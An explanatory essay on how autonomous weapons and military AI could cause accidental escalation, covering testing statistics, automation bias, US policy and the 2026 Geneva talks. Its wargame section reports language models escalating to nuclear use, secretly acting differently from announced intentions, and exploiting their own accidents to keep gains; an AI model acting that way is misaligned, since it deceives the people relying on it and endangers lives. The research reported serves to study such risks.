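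In past crises, people have stopped the escalation to war at different points. In 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgement over the machine and correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, leaders had days to think. The recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers total 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026).

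The Vincennes shootdown did not lead to a war between the United States and Iran. But Iran had already been fighting Iraq for almost eight years, and a stronger rival might not show the same restraint. When Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their Himalayan border in 2020, both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with earlier agreements. An armed robot at the border would hold its fire only if engineers had foreseen the situation.

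### Whether leaders retaliate for a lost machine

Using machines in place of people could also make war less likely, because leaders have less reason to retaliate when nobody has died. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

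The case supports the argument about retaliation, but it also suggests that governments may be more willing to shoot at machines. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire on a nearby American aircraft with 35 people on board. Iran may therefore have been more likely to fire on the drone because it had no crew, and the response may have been milder for the same reason.

Leaders may also take more risks with machines, as CNAS suggests. Suppose the loss of a drone is a fifth as likely to bring retaliation as the loss of a crewed aircraft. If an army sends ten times as many drones into a disputed area as it would crewed aircraft, and loses them at the same rate, the expected number of retaliations doubles. The argument also applies only to lost machines, so a government has no such reason for restraint when someone else's drone kills its soldiers.

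### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes, then recovered most of the loss in less than an hour. Much of the trading came from computer programs that reacted to price changes, including changes caused by other programs. People who worry about inadvertent escalation often compare this "flash crash" to how automated weapons might interact.

A simple model shows how it could happen. Suppose each attack provokes k automated attacks in return, on average. One misfire then leads to

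1 + k + k² + k³ + …

attacks in total. If k is 0.5 the total is 2, and if k is 0.9 it is 10. If k is 1 or more, the attacks continue until the weapons run out of ammunition or a person intervenes.

The two sides will usually respond at different rates. If one army's machines answer each attack with 0.8 attacks on average and the other's with 1.5, the number of attacks grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 each time both sides have responded. The first army could test its own machines and find that they launch fewer attacks than they receive, but it still would not know whether a real fight would grow, because that also depends on its rival's response rate, which the rival keeps secret.

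The comparison with markets understates the danger, because no one can pause the fighting between two armies or reverse the deaths it causes. During the flash crash, by contrast, an exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, which gave prices time to settle, and exchanges later cancelled many of the trades.

In other respects the comparison overstates the danger. Trading programs can reach each other in a fraction of a second and place orders without human approval. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover ten kilometres, which may be long enough for a commander to intervene, and most weapons still need a person's approval before each attack. The comparison fits best where automatic air defences face fast missiles, and much less well where slow drones face each other across a border.

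### Eckersley's argument

In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (an American digital rights group), Peter Eckersley describes four dangers of military AI. Enemies can fool learned models, they can hack the computers the models run on, and systems trained by reinforcement learning behave unpredictably. The fourth danger, which Eckersley considers the greatest, is that automated systems will interact in ways nobody can predict and start or escalate a conflict by accident.

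Eckersley argues that people have built systems too complex for anyone to reason about reliably. By his account, one trader placing orders by hand helped cause the flash crash because much larger automated systems reacted to those orders. A program written by a single graduate student once disabled a large fraction of the computers on the internet. In 2016, malicious software on home routers and security cameras cut off services such as PayPal and the BBC for about two hours at a time. Eckersley expects large numbers of automated weapons and sensors to be similarly unstable. He acknowledges that engineers can generally recover from failures in markets and networks, but warns that they may not be able to recover from failures in systems that select targets or respond to incoming missiles.

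He concludes that no army can manage this risk alone, because the danger lies in how its systems interact with a rival's. He therefore thinks armies benefit when their rivals' weapons are predictable. In peacetime, for example, the United States would be worse off if Russia deployed autonomous weapons that reacted unexpectedly to situations missing from their training data.

Eckersley explains well why ordinary testing could miss the problem. His case for ranking accidental conflict above every other danger is weaker, because he doesn't estimate how likely it is and relies on examples from outside war. There is no publicly known case of two rivals' autonomous weapons starting a conflict, but this is weak evidence of safety because few such weapons have operated near each other outside an existing war. His other three dangers also matter here, because a fooled or hacked weapon could fire first.

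### Wargames with people and language models

Because real cases are so rare, researchers use wargames, in which people or programs play the leaders of countries in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Emery, who found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery suggested that the computer models left out the non-material harms of war, and that players need to feel the weight of their decisions. The programs in those wargames were much simpler than today's language models. According to Payne, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a later wargame about a crisis between the United States and China.

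Rivera and colleagues tested five language models without any human players. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 days. Each day they could send messages and choose from 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear strikes. The prompts told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. The researchers gave each action a score,

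2ˣ − 4

where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear attack. A de-escalating action therefore scores −2 and a nuclear attack 60, so it takes 30 peaceful actions to cancel out one nuclear attack.

The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios. None of the models showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days, and some runs had sudden jumps in escalation that were hard to predict. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average daily score per country rose from about 10 to 26. Only 0.21% of its actions were nuclear, but it took so many actions that it made an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 made none.

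Those models are now several generations old. Payne had three newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The computer occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was a mistake.

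Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Three times, a model's action reached all-out nuclear war, the top of the scale, and two of those were accidents. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. It had already escalated a long way by then, so these accidents resemble a misfire late in a nuclear crisis more than one at a quiet border. Models sometimes planned to exploit their own accidents instead of trying to undo the damage. In one game, Gemini decided to use its apparent recklessness to keep the territory it had gained.

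At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which included surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline but in every game with one, so a test without time pressure would have made it look much safer than it was.

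*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which country made the decision. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

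Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

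These results look much milder than Payne's, partly because a game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game had about 31 choices between the two players. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

That is still only half of the 95% in the games. The remaining difference probably comes from the design of the games, which had winners and losers, often had a deadline, and included one leader with a risk-tolerant profile.

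The percentages from a wargame are not probabilities of war, because they depend on the options, the prompts and the stakes, and human players know that nobody will die. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so their results cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than officials would be. In a small sample of escalation questions, the models were allowed to reject all the listed options and did so 12 times out of 64, often proposing to combine options or attach conditions to them.

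A wargame between language models also provides almost no evidence about how often a drone will misfire, but it is more relevant to what happens afterwards if leaders ask a model for advice or let it choose a response. Wargames are most useful for finding failures that planners had not anticipated, such as GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline. Armies would have to repeat the tests on their own systems, because a model with other instructions and tools may behave differently, and developers have already replaced models such as GPT-5.2.

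### Whether drones alone could cause a global catastrophe

Researchers disagree about how many deaths count as a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions of the world, within a period of minutes to several years. They think autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach it by themselves in the near future, mainly because of cost and production capacity.

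Maas and colleagues examine an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the cost of attacks with very small drones that each kill one person. At $100 a drone, with half of the attacks succeeding, causing 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones and $20 million, or $40 million if the price is doubled to allow for delivery. An American B61 nuclear bomb, which could kill a similar number of people in a city, costs an estimated $4.9 million, not counting the aircraft. By these figures, the drones would cost more than existing weapons of mass destruction, although Maas and colleagues say not dramatically more, and the drones may be easier to obtain.

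The paper cites a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. But consumers bought around five million drones in 2020 alone, so the paper accepts that civilian factories could make enough armed drones to cause a catastrophe if they switched to weapons.

The war in Ukraine has overtaken that forecast. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year. That planned purchase is more than 2,000 times the forecast for the whole world over ten years. By Aguirre's method, killing a million people would take two million drones. Even if each drone cost $1,000, to pay for a longer range and a computer that can choose targets, the total would be about $4 billion, which a large army could afford.

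The difficulty of making enough drones is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out a catastrophe, but other obstacles remain. If half of 4.5 million drones each killed one person, more than two million people would die in a year. Far fewer have died in any year of the war in Ukraine, partly because many drones miss, are jammed or hit equipment, and soldiers take cover. Attacks on unprotected civilians could be deadlier, but small drones have a short range, and an attacker would have to get enormous numbers of them to several parts of the world.

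An attack with autonomous weapons that killed a million people would almost certainly be deliberate. If each mistaken attack killed two people, an accident would have to involve 500,000 of them to kill that many. Even a correlated failure could do so only if armies had huge numbers of weapons active near people at once. An accident with autonomous weapons is more likely to cause a catastrophe by starting a war between countries that have far more destructive weapons.

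### AI near nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues consider AI around nuclear weapons more dangerous than drones, chiefly because the arsenals already exist. AI could cause a catastrophe just by making their use more likely. The two bombs the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 killed at least 214,000 people, and an American war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million. Some climate scientists think that smoke from 100 nuclear explosions over cities and industrial areas could cripple agriculture worldwide, although others dispute the models.

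A government could let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, but few seem interested. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could partly automate retaliation if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership. Accounts differ on how it worked. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

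AI can also affect a decision that people make. It could help detect missile launches, but real nuclear attacks are so rare that engineers would have to train it on simulated ones. The rarity also makes most alarms false, as it does for a drone searching for scarce targets. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises one false alarm every ten years. The share of its alarms that are right is about

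0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

Halving the false alarms would raise the chance that an alarm is real to only about 2%. An officer in Petrov's position would still be right to doubt the system, but might find it harder to do so if the system had a reputation for being almost perfect.

AI outside the launch system could also lead to nuclear war. Maas and colleagues warn that autonomous naval drones could track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A country that feared losing its submarines might feel pressure to use its missiles first. Even a drone sent only to watch a submarine could look like preparation for an attack, and if the two collided, the submarine's owner might not believe it was an accident. Hackers using AI could disrupt warning or communication systems, and faster conventional wars could leave leaders less time to decide. Maas and colleagues do not estimate how likely these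 scenarios are.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, gives reasons to doubt them. Armed forces want to control their most destructive weapons, so they have little reason to hand launch decisions to unreliable software. Faster detection could give leaders more time to check a warning. Even if a mobile missile launcher is found, it may move before a weapon arrives, and watching whole oceans for submarines would take vast numbers of sensors.

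The article argues that the danger depends largely on whether a country believes it could still strike back after a nuclear attack. A country confident of this can wait when a warning arrives, and has little to gain from risky automation. One that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has more reason to automate, and the article suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could find automation more tempting than the United States would. The risk is likely to be highest when people first adopt a system and trust it too much. Later, after some visible failures, they may trust it too little and ignore a correct report that an alarm is false.

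## Whether testing, human control and rules can limit the risk

To trust a weapon the right amount, soldiers need to know roughly how often it fails. Armies try to measure this by testing, but showing that failures are rare takes a great many trials.

### How many trials an army needs

If a weapon fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, an army needs so many trials that a weapon with a rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

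(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

To support a claim that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 4,700 trials in total. Ukraine's September trial of guidance systems allowed each company at most three attempts. Even a drone that hit its target all three times could have a true failure rate as high as 63%.

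A series of 3,000 destructive trials would cost $3 million with $1,000 drones but $9 billion with $3 million missiles, so engineers have to test expensive weapons mostly without firing them. They can test a target detector on recorded pictures. When targets are rare, the detector must wrongly flag no more than one harmless object in 4,500. Confirming that it meets this limit would take about 13,500 varied pictures of harmless objects with no false alarms, which is feasible.

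All of this assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon. If a share w of real attacks happens in conditions that the tests left out, the tests put no limit on the failure rate there, and the overall rate could be as high as

(1 − w) × p + w

Suppose tests suggest that a weapon fails once in 1,000 uses, but 5% of its real uses occur in conditions that the tests did not cover and in which it always fails. Its overall failure rate is then 5.1%, about 50 times the rate the tests suggested. Because an enemy can create such conditions deliberately, the Department of Defense requires realistic tests that include enemy countermeasures. The test estimate also assumes that the trials are independent, and 3,000 flights over the same field in the same week do not meet that assumption.

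Simulation lets engineers run millions of trials, including ones too dangerous to do for real, such as flying a drone over a crowd. It is good at finding faults in situations the engineers thought to include. But a million simulated flights without a failure cannot show that the simulator models smoke or jamming accurately, so engineers still need real flights to check it, as they did with the X-62A.

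Updates make testing harder still. A weapon that receives new software every month would need 36,000 real trials a year to re-establish a rate of one in 1,000 each time. The Pentagon instead requires enough retesting to confirm that a change has not weakened critical safety features, with automated tools and simulation wherever feasible. According to the Congressional Research Service, this also applies to changes that come from machine learning. Rerunning old test cases can show that an update has broken something that used to work, for example if training on new vehicles has made a network worse at recognising others, but it cannot reveal mistakes about objects that those cases do not include.

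Testing is most useful for finding frequent failures in foreseeable conditions, including faults that all copies of a weapon share. It will usually miss rare combinations of events and whatever an enemy invents later.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The theory of normal accidents comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that careful design cannot make a system safe if it is both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and a fault in a tightly coupled system spreads before anyone can step in.

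Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons and uses Three Mile Island to explain it. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Two valve faults, which the operators were slow to find, mattered only because the pumps had shut off. The whole sequence took 13 seconds. Each fault was simple, but the combination was almost impossible to predict. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of faulty parts and 161,700 groups of three, so engineers cannot test them all.

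In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied "high-reliability organisations", which ran dangerous systems with surprisingly few accidents. On American aircraft carriers, for example, even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw something wrong. Crews trained constantly, reported their own mistakes and, in an emergency, deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank.

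The US Navy's submarine record is good evidence that organisation matters. The navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the last of these losses it introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, and it has since lost only one submarine, which the programme had not certified. But when the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he found many near-accidents in an organisation with strong reasons to be careful, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better.

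The two views conflict less than they seem to. If good organisation cuts the chance of a serious accident to one in 100,000 per mission, the chance of at least one in 300,000 missions is still

1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Perrow would be right that an accident was almost certain eventually, but the organisation would still have prevented most of the accidents a careless one would have had. The amount of harm the remaining accident does is what matters for weapons.

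The carriers' methods are hard to apply to autonomous weapons. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations for years, watched by experienced people who can halt the work. Nobody is watching a drone without a radio link, and a front-line unit may receive a different model every few months. The methods are much better suited to ships and air-defence batteries with permanent crews. They could prevent accidents there that build up from small, visible faults, but would do little to prevent an error in the final seconds of a weapon's flight.

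### How far people trust automated advice

Human approval, which Scharre calls a natural fail-safe, works only if the person notices the failure, and experiments suggest that people often do not.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer that watched the instruments and gave advice. The computer was usually right. When it failed to point out a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

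When no alarm sounds, a supervisor on the loop can make the first kind of error by failing to notice that a weapon has gone wrong. An operator in the loop can make the second by approving a wrong target. With the detector that raised 1,196 alarms, of which only 198 were right, an operator who accepted 65% of the wrong ones would approve 649 of them. If the operator also approved every real target, 23% of the attacks would be on real targets, compared with 17% without a human check. The 65% comes from students in a flight simulator and is not an estimate for soldiers, but the calculation shows that an uncritical check achieves little.

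Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested a decision closer to a military one in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then one of the pictures again without its mark, and had to decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision about who was an enemy in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another. The robot's advice reduced their accuracy from about 70% to about 50%.

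These participants made up their own minds before they saw the software's answer, as is often suggested for operators, and still deferred to it. The task was hard, however, and they could not look again. An operator with a clear picture and time to study it would have better grounds for keeping their own judgment.

Training may help. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew the most did so less. Armies could also measure this excessive trust by slipping known civilian vehicles into an operator's queue during exercises and counting how many the operator approves. Airport security agencies do something similar when they add pictures of fake weapons to X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention.

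Even a well-trained operator can run out of time. Suppose one person oversees ten drones, each of which raises an alarm every two minutes. The operator then gets five alarms a minute and has 12 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the operator can handle only three a minute, and after ten minutes 20 alarms are waiting. The operator can then let targets escape or approve attacks on them without a proper check, and commanders are likely to complain more about the escapes. In missile defence, the operator may have time for only one glance.

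Jamming has a similar effect because a weak signal blurs the operator's picture. The operator then relies more on the software's label, at a time when the software may also be less accurate. If the link fails altogether, a person can approve an attack only before launch, when nobody has yet seen the target.

Human control works best against errors that look absurd, such as a water tank labelled as a gun turret, and against long runs of wrong attacks. It is weak against mistakes that look plausible on a screen, as when the Patriot operator accepted the identification of an allied jet as a missile.

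### Limits that work without a radio link

An army can restrict a weapon before launch so that it does less harm if nobody can communicate with it afterwards. Some of the main limits are more dependable than others because each relies on a different part of the weapon.

| Limit | What it relies on | Accidents it prevents | Accidents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Accurate navigation | Attacks on objects far from the battle | Mistakes inside the area, or anywhere if the enemy fakes the drone's position |
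| Duration | A clock | Attacks after civilians have moved in or a ceasefire has begun | Mistakes soon after launch |
| Target type | The recognition model | Attacks on things the model correctly identifies as off limits | Attacks on things it misidentifies |
| Ammunition | The number of warheads on board | Long runs of wrong attacks by one weapon | The first wrong attack, and mistakes by many weapons at once |

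Limits on time and ammunition are the most reliable, because a timer or an empty magazine stops the attack even when the software is wrong about everything else. The limit on target type is the least reliable on its own, because it fails whenever the detector misidentifies a target. It works much better when the permitted targets are easy to recognise, such as active radars, than when they include trucks of any kind.

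A smaller area helps because the weapon comes across fewer harmless objects. If a district has 50 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, a drone that searches 20 square kilometres can expect ten false alarms. In one square kilometre it can expect 0.5, but the chance of at least one is still

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Shrinking the area is no substitute for choosing one with hardly any civilians. The Swedish test drone relied on a map drawn by humans, and the quality of such a map depends on what its makers know about the people living in the area.

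The limits also work better together. A loitering munition with one warhead, a 20-minute timer and a small search area has a low damage potential even if its detector is poor. But if an army launches 1,000 of them at once, the same fault could affect them all, so an army that wants to contain such a failure also has to limit how many it launches together. None of these limits stops users from deliberately setting the search area around a city.

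### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense already requires most of these measures. Under its directive on autonomy, a weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for further instructions. Operators must have clear displays and a procedure for switching the weapon off. The department must also monitor weapons in service for changes that require more testing.

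Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. A new version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the earlier version.

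Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the review if they attack objects and not people. This probably includes Patriot batteries. Exempt systems must still pass the ordinary tests. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver to its defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

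Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the review has achieved. Breaking Defense describes an earlier Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet had to go through it, either because no proposed weapon met the conditions or because officials had waived the review for those that did. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the department for months about reviews under the revised policy, but the department did not answer.

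The central requirement is also vague. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Just Security points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The vagueness is reasonable for a policy that covers both ship defences and drones over cities, but it makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

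The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one unannounced. The memorandum calls for fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct.

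Senator Ruben Gallego warned a week later that a hurried revision could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) added that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country to make that country's government expel American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause accidents even if they gave it no advantage on the battlefield.

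A draft Senate defence bill, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), would put the rules into law and add detail. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, and records of how the software selected each target. The bill would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate's provisions may not survive.

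The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A requirement for thousands of realistic trials would have little effect without enough people to run them. With proper funding, the American rules could stop the armed forces from fielding badly tested weapons in peacetime. The rules are weakest during a war, when officials are most likely to grant waivers.

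### International declarations and proposed bans

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. They agree to test military AI for clearly defined uses, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, train personnel not to rely on it uncritically, and build in the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. It probably helps most by spreading good practice among armies that already want it, which could prevent accidents caused by ignorance. It would not stop a government from accepting the risk of accidents in order to field a weapon sooner.

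Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The rules would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and would limit the types of target, area, duration and scale of use for the rest.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would most clearly rule out one that goes on learning after launch, because nobody could have tested its later behaviour. It is harder to decide how much unpredictability is too much. Engineers cannot predict how a neural network will classify every truck, but they can estimate how often it will be wrong in stated conditions. A workable rule might therefore require evidence that a weapon rarely fails in a particular kind of mission, and forbid its use in others. Well-tested weapons could still cause accidents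 under such a rule, including through faults too rare for any test to find.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members customarily decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

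Support for a new treaty had been growing. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, and 156 backed a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons that year. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt the draft or a stronger version. It particularly valued the draft's combination of bans and restrictions, and its emphasis on people's role in the use of force.

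The United States and Russia were the main opponents. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in September that diplomats doubted the experts would agree on any text. The experts did agree on one, but only after weakening it.

At the review conference in November, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" this instrument and have it include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate"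 had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

The experts have no mandate to negotiate a treaty. They will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that any rules must take account of states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one.

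Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. A text could still emerge in 2028, but the two countries that resisted a treaty this time will be able to block one then.

The Russian and American argument is partly right, because existing law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that cannot distinguish them from soldiers. But the law does not specify how much testing an autonomous weapon needs, how long it may search for targets, or whether someone must be able to recall it, and these details determine how often accidents happen.

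Løvold thinks that states serious about the problem will have to negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A similar treaty could make autonomous weapons harder to sell and less respectable to use, but it would not bind some of the armies most likely to field them in large numbers.

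Compliance would also be hard to check, because an inspector looking at a drone's hardware could not tell whether its software waits for approval. A treaty could prevent accidents by getting many armies to adopt mission limits at once, since no army will adopt them alone if it fears falling behind. It would not prevent accidents caused by technical faults in weapons that comply, or by weapons whose owners break the treaty.

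### Agreements on incidents

Rivals may find it easier to agree on how their weapons behave near each other than on which weapons to give up. CNAS's report on AI and international stability proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Under the 1972 agreement, warships keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks, and the two navies meet regularly to discuss what went wrong. The agreement was much easier to accept because it limited neither side's fleet.

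Two countries might agree, for example, that their unmanned boats will never fire first and will turn away at a fixed distance. Engineers would have to build such rules into the boats beforehand. The countries could also set up a direct line for reporting a malfunction.

In the invented example of a misfire leading to war, the risk was 0.3% a year. If a hotline and agreed signals halved the chance that the rival thinks a misfire was deliberate, the risk would fall to 0.15%, even if the weapons were no more reliable. Rules against firing first could also make misfires rarer, so long as the software can detect when they apply.

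Such an agreement would not protect civilians in a war already under way or soldiers killed by their own side's weapons. It would not stop deliberate provocation either. In 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, although the 1972 agreement was in force. Sharing a weapon's records would make it harder to pass off an intended attack as a malfunction, but the records might also reveal how the weapon chooses targets.

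### Reporting accidents and near misses

Armies could learn more about the risk of accidents by also recording near misses. If a weapon causes an accident in one of every 10,000 attacks and a near miss in one of every 100, its users can expect to see a near miss long before an accident. Civil aviation already records near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The system has collected more than two million reports.

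The Senate's draft defence bill would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could prevent accidents that have warning signs, such as a detector that repeatedly mistakes the same kind of van for an army truck. It would help little with faults that give no warning, or with single-use drones that destroy the evidence. Armies could partly replace the lost evidence by flying some missions with reusable drones that carry the same software but no explosive, and studying what they would have attacked.

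Sharing reports between countries would help most where several armies use versions of the same public model, since one army's near miss could reveal a fault in the others' weapons too. But an enemy could also use the reports to recreate the situations in which a weapon fails. Allies can probably share them in confidence, while rivals are more likely to share only reports of incidents that both sides have already seen, such as a collision between two unmanned boats.
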